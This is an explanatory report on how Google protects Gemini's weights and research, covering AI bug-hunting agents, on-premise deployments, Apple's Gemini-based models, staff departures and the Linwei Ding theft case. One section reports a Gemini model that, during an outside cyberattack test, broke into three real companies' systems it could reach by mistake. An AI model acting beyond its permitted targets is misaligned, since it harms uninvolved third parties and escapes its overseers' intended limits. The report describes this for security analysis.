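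A review also can't show that the hardware is free of flaws. Swidowski and colleagues excluded attacks that infer secrets from patterns of memory use, and they couldn't examine one of Intel's start-up checks because its source code wasn't available. In September, The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack called DDRop, which defeats both Intel's and AMD's memory protection. It blocks new data from reaching memory, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were current. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine, so Google's guards and locked doors would be important defences.

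### Flaw-hunting with DeepMind's own models

Google DeepMind also helps Google's security researchers. In 2024, Project Zero and the Chrome security team worked on Naptime, a project that gave language models specialized tools for finding flaws. Then, in November, DeepMind and Project Zero introduced Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws.

Big Sleep's best-known success began in 2025, when analysts at the Google Threat Intelligence Group saw signs that attackers were preparing to exploit a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The analysts couldn't identify the flaw, but Big Sleep found it. Google Cloud said it believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in real use. Techzine reports that Google credited the agent that summer with finding multiple real flaws since its introduction. Google has a public tracker for Big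 Sleep's disclosed findings, but there doesn't seem to be a recent published total.

The agent has also found flaws in Chrome, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The Chrome team built another Gemini-based system in early 2026 and used it to find a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already compromised the part of Chrome that displays web pages could have used the flaw to read files on the user's computer. Because DeepMind's staff open many internal applications in a browser, a flaw like this could expose research documents.

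Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Gemini shouldn't get all the credit for that total, because outsiders also sent in far more reports than in 2025. A more direct measure of the AI checks is the more than 20 flaws that automatic scans of new code stopped from reaching users in May, according to Android Authority's *Google is rebuilding Chrome security using AI to catch hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

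DeepMind built an agent called CodeMender to repair software flaws after they are found. It looks for the cause of a flaw, proposes a change to the code, and tests whether the change breaks anything. TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* quotes Popa and Flynn as saying that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025.

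That count is now a year old, and CodeMender has since become much more widely available. In July 2026, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that Google would attach CodeMender's repairs to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. During the test phase, Google's engineers review each repair before the project's maintainers see it. Google also offers CodeMender to its cloud customers.

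Google has published totals for CodeMender and Chrome that cover software whose code is largely public, but only examples for private code. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) says that CodeMender, using a model specialized in security, is finding and fixing flaws in Google's internal code, including that of Cloud, Ads and YouTube. In one case, Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team ran the model for two hours. It found flaws in public interfaces that would let an attacker run code on Google's machines, and a memory error in a "sensitive production service". It then wrote an attack on that service that worked every time, despite two standard defences.

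This is the most direct public evidence that DeepMind's models help secure the production environment where Gemini runs. It also shows that Google's earlier checks had all missed a serious flaw. Popa and Flynn don't name the service, so it may be unrelated to Gemini.

Google has started using its Gemini 4 models for the same work. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google is giving its own teams and selected outside defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity requests. Argon has rewritten 32,000 lines of libgav1, Google's video decoder, in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Project Zero had reported two flaws in libgav1 that September, but it isn't clear whether the rewrite removes them. A rewrite of more than 800,000 lines of the kernel in Fuchsia,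 another Google operating system, was still under review.

The newer Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding weaknesses in complex software, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the Chrome team's claim that Carbon was more than ten times better than a rival's model at producing high-quality repairs. Both results come from Google, and neither measures how many flaws Carbon has removed from the systems that store Gemini.

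### Does DeepMind benefit more than its rivals?

Once Linux's developers publish a fix, every company that uses Linux can install it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google's spending on finding flaws doesn't give DeepMind an advantage over them. Google also benefits when others find flaws. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) describes how another company's AI system found all twelve of the new flaws announced in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption.

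Google could gain a head start over other Linux users by protecting its own servers as soon as Project Zero found a flaw. The head start would last only until the public fix, which took between 7 and 31 days for this year's five kernel flaws. The new deadlines will reduce the longest possible head start from 90 days to 30. It is unclear whether Project Zero warns Google's server engineers early at all.

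Google had already applied the fix for a flaw in AMD's processors when it told its customers about the problem, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. AMD says that an attacker with administrator rights could use the flaw to load malicious microcode, the processor's internal instructions, and so expose a protected virtual machine. Manufacturers often give fixes to their large customers in advance, so other cloud companies may have applied this one just as early.

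Google also learns things from the hardware reviews that don't appear in published fixes. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that its 2023 review gave it a better understanding of how TDX works, which could guide how it uses the technology. Google isn't the only company with this kind of access, since Intel did a similar joint review with Microsoft.

DeepMind may benefit from working closely with Project Zero, since researchers who have built Big Sleep together can ask each other for advice, and DeepMind's security staff can learn how expert attackers think. No public record shows how much time, if any, Project Zero's members spend on DeepMind's own systems.

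The case for a private benefit is strongest for code that only Google can see. Researchers everywhere search Linux for flaws, but outsiders can't read the code of Borg or of the systems that store Gemini's checkpoints. If Google's staff miss a flaw there, an intruder may be the next to find it. A team that can search this code with an unrestricted Gemini model therefore gives DeepMind a benefit that a published Linux fix doesn't.

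Rivals can do some of this too. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says more than 650 organizations have joined the Fairwind Program, through which Google shares its advanced security models. Other frontier developers can presumably use their own models without restrictions. But a developer that rents its servers can't inspect most of the private software beneath them and has to trust the cloud company to do so. Google can search everything from the model down to the chip's firmware, although it has far more code to search.

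## Where do Google's models and research leave the company's protection?

Google can search and guard only the systems it runs, and some of what DeepMind produces ends up elsewhere. Some customers run Gemini on their own machines, Apple builds its models with Gemini technology, and outside firms test Google's models for dangerous abilities. Google also publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and researchers who leave take their knowledge with them.

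### Gemini on customers' own machines

Some banks, hospitals and governments can't send sensitive data to a cloud company. Google Distributed Cloud lets them run Google's software, including Gemini, in their own buildings. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The air-gapped version has no connection to outside networks and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, while Google manages the software over the internet.

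Air-gapped customers have been able to use Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The connected version entered public preview that September, and a Google Cloud technical page from June 2026 lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash for it. Sambi's April announcement describes a broader offer for connected customers, a preview of "the latest Gemini Flash models", which air-gapped customers already had. Flash is Google's smaller, cheaper line, so most of the models available are not its most capable.

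Because the customer has the machine, Google uses confidential computing to hide Gemini's weights from them. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says the technology protects "model weights and prompt data in use". Google is therefore more explicit about hiding the weights from customers than from its own staff.

For the connected version, Google Cloud requires a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The customer buys the server and gives Google its identification details, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Gemini then runs inside a confidential virtual machine. The customer can send it questions but shouldn't be able to look inside. The eight chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would fit only if Google rounded the weights.

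The server has to keep proving to Google through remote attestation that it is running the approved software. If it loses contact for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machine shuts down until the connection returns. This limits how long someone can work on a running machine after unplugging it from the internet. The time limit wouldn't stop a thief who could already read the weights, because the server's 100-gigabit-a-second network ports could send 2 terabytes in under three minutes. The main protection is therefore the encryption and isolation of the virtual machine.

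An air-gapped machine can't contact Google. Cirrascale, an American company that rents out AI servers, offers Gemini in both connected and air-gapped form. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, says in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory and disappears when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. To update the model, Cirrascale can briefly connect the machine to Google over a private line or replace the machine.

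Driggers is selling the product, and he doesn't cite an outside test of these protections. He calls the model "full blown Gemini" without specifying which version. His description may not fit every installation. Google Cloud's connected server has six large drives for the virtual machines that serve Gemini, and those drives may hold an encrypted copy of the weights. Such a copy would be safe as long as only an approved machine could get the key.

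Weights are harder to protect in a customer's building than in a Google data center. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for maintaining the hardware, so the customer's staff need physical access to the server. That access would make DDRop, the attack on Intel's and AMD's memory protection, easier to carry out. DDRop might still not expose the weights, since most of them are in the Nvidia chips' memory while the model runs.

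Most customers have little reason to attack their own server, and a bank that did so would risk a lawsuit and the loss of the service. A government with its own hardware laboratory might be less worried about either. Even if the customer is honest, one of its employees could attack the server, or an outsider could break in. Google can reduce the risk by choosing its customers carefully and keeping its best models on its own premises, but every installation adds a site that Google's guards don't protect.

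Google plans to give up more control over some copies of Gemini. In the Taiwanese report *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, 葉 (2026) writes that Google intends to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners operate for customers in Europe and elsewhere. A partner could run the system for 12 months without any connection to Google and could block Google's updates.

European customers want this independence so that a foreign government or company can't switch off their systems. But a 30-minute limit like the one on the connected version would defeat that purpose. A partner that blocked updates might also block a fix for a flaw that exposed the weights. Google hasn't announced a launch date, and 葉 doesn't report how the company would protect the weights from the partners.

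### Where do Apple's Gemini-based models run?

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. In a joint statement quoted by AppleInsider, the companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling larger requests in data centers. At the time, that system used only Apple's own servers.

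*Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites press reports that Apple would get a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, modified to run on Apple's servers, and would fine-tune Google's models itself. If those reports were right, the companies planned to put a very large set of Gemini weights in Apple's buildings. The article also says that a more capable model might run on Google's servers, and it cites a Financial Times report that the deal was a cloud-computing contract instead of a license, which would fit a model that stayed on Google's servers.

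By March, Apple had asked Google to look into setting up servers for Siri in Google's data centers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026). In June, The Next Web reported that the rebuilt Siri used a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud. Apple confirms that its most demanding tasks run there but doesn't give the model's size. The largest Gemini-based model in Apple's products therefore seems to be in Google's data centers.

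Smaller models run on Apple's own servers and on people's phones. Apple says it used "the technologies behind" Gemini to build the whole range, which could mean it adapted Gemini's weights or trained new models on Gemini's answers. Someone who extracted a model from an iPhone might therefore get modified Gemini weights or only a small model trained to imitate Gemini. In either case, a model small enough for a phone is well below the frontier.

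Apple's models running in Google's data centers aren't fully under Google's control. Apple controls the software and aims to prevent anyone, including administrators, from getting privileged access to a running machine. It keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, it requires proof from security hardware made by at least two independent suppliers.

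Apple designed all this to protect its users' requests, but like Private AI Compute, it should also make the model harder for a Google administrator to copy. However, the weights' safety now depends on Apple's code as well as Google's, and Google's security staff may be less able to see what happens inside these machines. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

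### The test run by Irregular

AI companies hire outside firms to check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the protected systems of three real companies during such a test by the Israeli company Irregular. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed this in September.

Irregular, which ran the test environment, has said the cause was human error. It had built the exercise around a fictional company whose name matched a real internet domain, and had accidentally left some test environments connected to the internet. The model then treated real systems as part of the exercise.

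Google says that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it caused no damage. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google didn't name the model but said it wasn't the latest one. Google also saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly, because they had done no harm. These are Google's own judgments, and outsiders can't check them with the three companies, which have not been named.

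The same problem affected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July and that Google was the last to disclose it. If Google first learned of the incident from Irregular, it did so about two months after its model broke into the three companies. An Irregular spokesperson told the press in September that Irregular had fixed all the known issues "weeks ago", according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

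None of these reports says that Gemini's weights left Google or that Irregular ever had a copy. A tester can send instructions to a model that runs on Google's servers and receive only its answers. A mistaken internet connection in the test environment could then let the model reach other companies' systems, but it wouldn't expose the weights. The same mistake would be much more dangerous if a tester kept the weights on its own machines. Google avoided that problem in its double-blind test by using an enclave.

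Weak security at a testing firm could still let an intruder get access to a model that Google hasn't released, or read test results describing how to get dangerous help from it. A firm that tests models for four leading developers would also be a more attractive target than one that works for Google alone.

### Gemma, which Google gives away

Google has published the weights of its Gemma models since February 2024. These models share research and technology with Gemini but are much smaller. The largest Gemma 3 model, released in 2025, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive.

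Once Google publishes the weights of a Gemma model, nobody needs to steal them, and the controls on access to Gemini's weights don't apply to them. A customer running Gemma on its own server can read the weights, which shouldn't be possible with Gemini. The main security decision comes before the release, when Google judges whether the model would be too dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. If Google later finds that it misjudged the risk, it can't take the weights back, because other people already have copies.

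Gemma also reveals some of Google's research. Anyone can study its architecture, and Google trained Gemma 3 partly by distilling another model, so Gemma 3 has some of that model's abilities. But releasing Gemma doesn't give anyone Gemini's weights, and Google can withhold methods that a thief inside the company might steal.

### Papers and the people who write them

Competitors built their businesses on the transformer, and Google DeepMind has since become more careful about what it publishes. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that researchers often had to persuade several staff members before they could publish. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer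 papers for general use now."

The newspaper based its account on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could continue to contribute to research. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, still describes the 2025 rules and mentions no relaxation of them.

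Publication review can't stop a researcher from changing jobs, so DeepMind uses non-compete clauses, which bar former employees from working for a competitor for a set time. TechSpot reported in 2025 that staff on projects such as Gemini often faced six-month restrictions, while senior researchers might face a year. Some received full pay while they waited, an arrangement known as garden leave. Google said it used non-competes "selectively" and that its contracts were in line with the market.

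| Tool | What it restricts | How long it lasts | What it can't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication review | Papers | Six months for strategic work on generative AI, or longer if reviewers refuse | Conversations between researchers |
| Non-compete clause | Where former employees work | Often six months, up to a year for senior staff | Use of the knowledge after it expires |
| Non-disclosure agreement | What employees reveal | Depends on the contract | Disclosures that Google can't detect or prove |

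Non-competes work better for DeepMind in London than in California, where the law makes almost all of them void. They are lawful in the UK, according to Futurism, as long as the company states which business interests it is protecting. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, describes proposals to reform them, so they may not stay lawful. If the UK banned them, DeepMind could still give its researchers long notice periods and pay them to stay at home.

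A six-month delay is useful because knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. RAND's researchers cite a rate of improvement at which the computing power needed for the same result halves every eight months. At that rate, methods six months newer need about 40% less computing power, and methods a year newer need about 65% less. A researcher who has waited a year therefore brings a competitor fewer current methods. But the researcher still has the skill that made those methods possible, and still knows which approaches failed at Google, which can save the competitor months of expensive experiments.

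Security engineering does little to stop departing employees from taking what they know. Google can limit who opens a document, revoke an account on the day someone leaves and record which files they copied. But the people who developed a training method have to know how it works, and they still know it after they leave. Google can reduce the problem by telling fewer people about each project, although researchers then miss ideas that would help them. Once someone has left, Google depends mostly on contracts, trade-secret law and the person's honesty.

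The law is also easier to apply to copied files than to remembered ideas. Copying a file leaves records, and a court can compare the copy with the original. If a former employee suggests a method at a new company, Google may never hear of it. Even if the method later appears in a competitor's product, the competitor may have worked it out independently, which is legal. Google would have to show that it didn't, and probably couldn't see the competitor's code before suing.

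This leaves Google exposed in 2026, because many researchers are leaving for its closest competitors. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track AI staff. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about 12 of these specialists for each one who left in mid-2023, but about two for each one who left by the third quarter of 2026.

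Some of the researchers who left Google knew a great deal. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI in June. In August, Jeff Dean, DeepMind's long-time chief scientist, left with three prominent colleagues to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. Nothing suggests that any of them took files or broke an agreement. But a senior researcher can help a competitor a great deal without doing either, for instance by recognizing which of the competitor's projects is likely to fail.

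Keeping researchers happy therefore helps protect secrets, and the publication rules may make that harder. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's position in the hiring market worsened as the rules tightened, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive to people who want to publish. The timing is weak evidence that the rules were responsible, since current and former staff also blamed higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Still, if a six-month embargo persuades a paper's author to join Anthropic, Google may lose more than it would have by publishing.

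## How have these defences performed against real thefts and intrusions?

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than a thousand internal documents, including designs for the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Unlike a researcher who leaves with only ideas, he left records of what he took. His trial in January 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to compare Google's controls with what an insider did. Two other cases are less well documented: criminal charges over chip secrets allegedly taken to Iran, and a break-in at a customer database. None of the three cases involved Gemini's weights.

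### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he helped make graphics processing units (GPUs, AI chips that Google buys from another company) run efficiently. The job gave him permission to read confidential information about the data centers' hardware and software and the AI models they supported.

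From May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023, he uploaded internal documents to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied their contents into Apple's Notes application on his Google laptop, then saved the notes as PDFs to upload. Prosecutors say this method helped him avoid immediate detection, but they don't explain why. Pasting text into a new file removes the original's name and any label attached to it, so Google's monitoring software may have treated the PDFs as his own notes. BeyondCorp would not have blocked him, because he was using his own account and a genuine company laptop.

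Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. Prosecutors say he uploaded more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

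The stolen secrets covered Google's TPU chips, the machines and software that combine thousands of them, the equivalent systems for GPUs, and a custom network card that moves data quickly between servers. The Department of Justice's original *Indictment* (2024) lists specifications for the fourth and sixth versions of the TPU, which Ding had taken by April 2023. Google didn't announce its sixth-generation chip, Trillium, until May 2024, so he seems to have copied plans for a product still in development.

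His method wouldn't have worked on a weights file, because nobody can paste 2 terabytes into a notes application.

### What exposed him

Google first caught Ding uploading files in December 2023, seven months after he had finished most of the copying. On December 2, while he was in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google had noticed by December 8, when an investigator questioned him. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work and didn't intend to leave Google. He signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy, but didn't mention the earlier uploads.

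Google left Ding's access in place. On December 14, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and on December 26 he resigned. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. He must therefore have downloaded them after signing the statement.

Google caught Ding only after learning, around December 29, that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in a public talk at a Beijing conference in November. It then suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network activity history, where it found the uploads. By then the first upload was 19 months old and the last was nearly eight months old. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

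Google's records contained evidence of the uploads long before anyone looked for it. If investigators had searched those records on December 8, they could have found the uploads three weeks earlier, perhaps before Ding made the copy on his own computer. Ding had access to unreleased chip designs and had put a work file in a personal account from China. That was a strong reason to investigate him further, even though Google can't investigate every employee who puts a work file in a personal account as a possible spy.

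### Which of Google's controls worked?

Trade-secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so prosecutors had a reason to describe Google's security favorably. They listed its controls at some length, and their account of Ding's movements shows how several of those controls performed.

| Control | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Software that monitors and logs certain data transfers | Did not lead Google to the uploads of 2022 and 2023 while they were happening; Google detected the December 2023 upload within six days |
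| Records of employees' network activity | Showed the earlier uploads once Google searched them |
| Badge readers and cameras | Another employee scanned Ding's badge while he was in China; camera footage later revealed this |
| An alert when an employee's badge and login are in different places | Prosecutors don't mention one |
| Automatic limits on network access for staff traveling to China | Did not prevent the December 2 upload |
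| Access to sensitive files only for staff whose work required it | Did not stop Ding, whose work gave him access |
| Contracts, a code of conduct and training | Ding signed the contract and the code, then broke them |

The missing location alert is puzzling, because Google compares the place where an employee's badge opens a door with the place from which the same account logs in. On December 8, the day Ding answered the investigator's questions, someone scanned his badge at his American office while he was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) identifies that person as Ding's former intern. Ding may not have logged in on the days when the other employee used his badge, or he may have disguised his connection. The alert may also have gone off without anyone connecting it with the upload.

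Ding had also spent almost five months in China from October 2022, in the middle of the main period of copying. Google tells employees to report remote work from abroad, but prosecutors don't say whether Ding did so or whether he uploaded anything during that trip.

### How much did he take?

Published counts of the files differ because prosecutors found more over time and because some counts cover only the trade secrets. The original indictment mentions more than 500 files, and the 2025 version more than 1,000. After the trial, the government put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets*. The trial focused on 105 of these documents, which the government said contained trade secrets.

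The Justice Department's figure of "more than two thousand pages" most likely refers to those 105 documents, which would average about 20 pages each. Bloomberg Government reports that Ding transferred 14,000 files, probably confusing files with pages. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* still gives the figure from the original indictment.

Limits on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped Ding. At 3 kilobytes of text per page, 14,000 pages come to about 42 megabytes, which even a connection capped at 1 megabit a second could send in under six minutes. The diagrams would add to that, but he had almost a year. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model from earlier is nearly 50,000 times as large as the text.

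### Were the documents secret?

On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The trial lasted 11 days, and the jury deliberated for three hours.

Ding's lawyers didn't dispute that he had copied the documents, but argued that the documents weren't trade secrets because Google had failed to protect them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), they claimed that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files. They also said that some files had no confidentiality notice, that Google had labeled a cartoon "Confidential", and that it had already published some of the technology in patents.

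Ding's lawyers said that "many" of the documents were open to 160,000 people, which would be almost the whole company. That is hard to reconcile with the indictment, in which prosecutors say that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work related to them. But the press reports don't trace the lawyers' number to a witness, and the other documents may have had much tighter limits.

The verdict doesn't show how well Google's security worked. To convict, the jury had to find that Google's measures were reasonable, and a company can meet that standard with contracts, passwords and training while still letting far too many people read a file. According to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria allowed James Pooley, an intellectual property lawyer due to testify as an expert, to discuss good practice in general but not Google's own practices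 or its response to Ding. His testimony therefore couldn't serve as an outside assessment of Google's security.

If the lawyers were even partly right, the weakness matters beyond this case, because BeyondCorp depends on people setting sensible limits on access. Poor labels can also weaken monitoring, since software finds confidential material more easily when people have marked it correctly.

The two sides also disagreed about what the documents were worth. The government's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, work that had taken Google more than ten years. His lawyers compared each secret to a single puzzle piece and said the value came from the billions Google had invested in machines. Both arguments have some force, because the designs could save a well-funded company years of mistakes, but a start-up without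 chips or factories couldn't do much with them. The defence also said that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the secrets.

### The sentence and the appeals

Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial, and Chhabria refused on June 29, 2026. In his order, Chhabria cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He postponed deciding whether Ding had also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

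Before the trial, Judge Chhabria ruled that economic espionage doesn't require a foreign government to sponsor the theft, Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to show what Ding intended when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Their strongest evidence came from later in 2023, when he applied to a talent program in Shanghai and planned to work with state bodies. Chhabria says in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* that it is very hard to infer Ding's intentions in April from what he did in September or October.

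On August 20, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). After that decision, the court record supports describing Ding as an employee who stole for his own business, but not as an agent of China.

Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence proposed three months of home confinement. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Some news pages from March wrongly reported that he had already been sentenced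 (e.g. Suresh, 2026, *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For ‘Economic Espionage’*).

The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a serious theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. A year in prison would still deter most engineers with good careers, though it might deter them less if a foreign company were offering a fortune.

Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" at the sentencing, but in August he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The earlier description is more worrying for Google, because it means a disorganized thief avoided discovery for 19 months. A more careful thief would not have pitched a company based on Google's technology at a public conference.

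The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On October 19, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up program) and three related companies. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft. The defence had not conceded that much, and the department didn't have to prove it to a jury. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors say Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of his company in exchange for capital, but the agreement doesn't show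 that the money was paid.

### Chip secrets allegedly taken to Iran

In February 2026, federal prosecutors in California charged three engineers with conspiracy, theft of trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, and obstruction of justice. Samaneh Ghandali and her sister Soroor had worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, had worked at a chip company. These are allegations, and much less of the evidence is public than in Ding's case.

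Prosecutors say the secrets concerned processor security and cryptography. Press reports identify the Google product as Tensor, the main chip in its Pixel phones, which is different from the TPUs that run Gemini. While at Google, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent hundreds of files to a messaging service. Google's internal security systems detected her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. Like Ding, she then signed a statement about the files. Prosecutors say she falsely claimed in it that she hadn't shared Google's confidential information outside the company.

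The engineers also allegedly photographed computer screens. The night before a trip to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of her husband's work screen, which showed his employer's secrets. Prosecutors say someone used a device linked to her to view those photographs in Iran.

Software that watches for file transfers can't detect an employee photographing a screen, because nothing leaves the company's network. Google can record which documents an employee opened, and it can ban phones from a few rooms, but it can't easily ban them for everyone who works on chips. Photographs are useless for stealing weights, because a screen might show a few thousand of the numbers in a model that has a trillion.

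Google caught Samaneh Ghandali's alleged transfers in the summer of 2023, when Ding's uploads had already been in its records for months. Its monitoring evidently detected some kinds of copying and missed others. Google also cut off Ghandali's access when it found the problem, but left Ding's in place for three more weeks.

### The Salesforce database

In June 2025, criminals got into a Google database held at Salesforce, which provides customer-records software to businesses. The database contained contact details and related notes for small and medium-sized businesses. The Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed the break-in that August. Google described the stolen data as basic and largely public information, such as business names.

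The group behind these attacks, which Google calls UNC6040, phones employees and pretends to be technical support. The caller persuades an employee to approve an application that looks like Salesforce's tool for exporting data, and the group then uses the application to copy the records. A security key doesn't prevent this, because the employee logs in to the real site with the real key and then gives the application permission to read the data.

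Google says it cut off the intruders' access after a short time, but it hasn't explained how it noticed them. Its analysts had published a warning about UNC6040's telephone calls that same month, yet the attackers still got in.

This is weak evidence about how secure Gemini is, because the database was on another company's service, outside the production environment. But an employee who approved the same kind of application for a service containing research documents could expose those documents. The trick would be much less useful for stealing the weights if opening them required a second person's approval.

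| Case | Asset at stake | Control that failed | Control that worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding, 2022 to 2023 | Designs for TPUs, GPU systems and network cards | Monitoring of uploads, and probably limits on who could read the files | Activity records, once Google searched them |
| Iran-related charges, alleged conduct up to 2023 | Security and cryptography designs for processors | Monitoring that couldn't prevent the first transfers or detect photographs | Detection of file transfers, followed by loss of access |
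| Salesforce database, June 2025 | Business contact details and notes | Approval of outside applications | Google cut off access after a short time |

### What can be concluded from the lack of a known theft of Gemini's weights?

No one has publicly reported a theft of Gemini's weights. How reassuring that is depends on who might have taken them. Criminals usually want money, so they would probably threaten to publish the weights or try to sell them, and either could attract attention. In the case Mandiant investigated, the criminals who stole a healthcare organization's AI model demanded payment. But public accounts of that theft don't name the victim, so even an extortion attempt can stay partly hidden.

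A state intelligence service that stole a model would have little reason to reveal the theft. It could run the model on its own machines or give it to a few trusted companies. If one of those companies released a product that answered questions much as Gemini does, outsiders might conclude that the company had trained its own model on Gemini's answers, because this practice, known as distillation, is now common.

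As an invented example, suppose someone thinks, before considering the lack of reports, that there is a 10% chance a thief has already copied Gemini's weights. If four out of five such thefts would be public by now, the lack of reports lowers that chance to about 2%. If only one in ten would be public, which seems more realistic for theft by a state, it falls only to about 9%.

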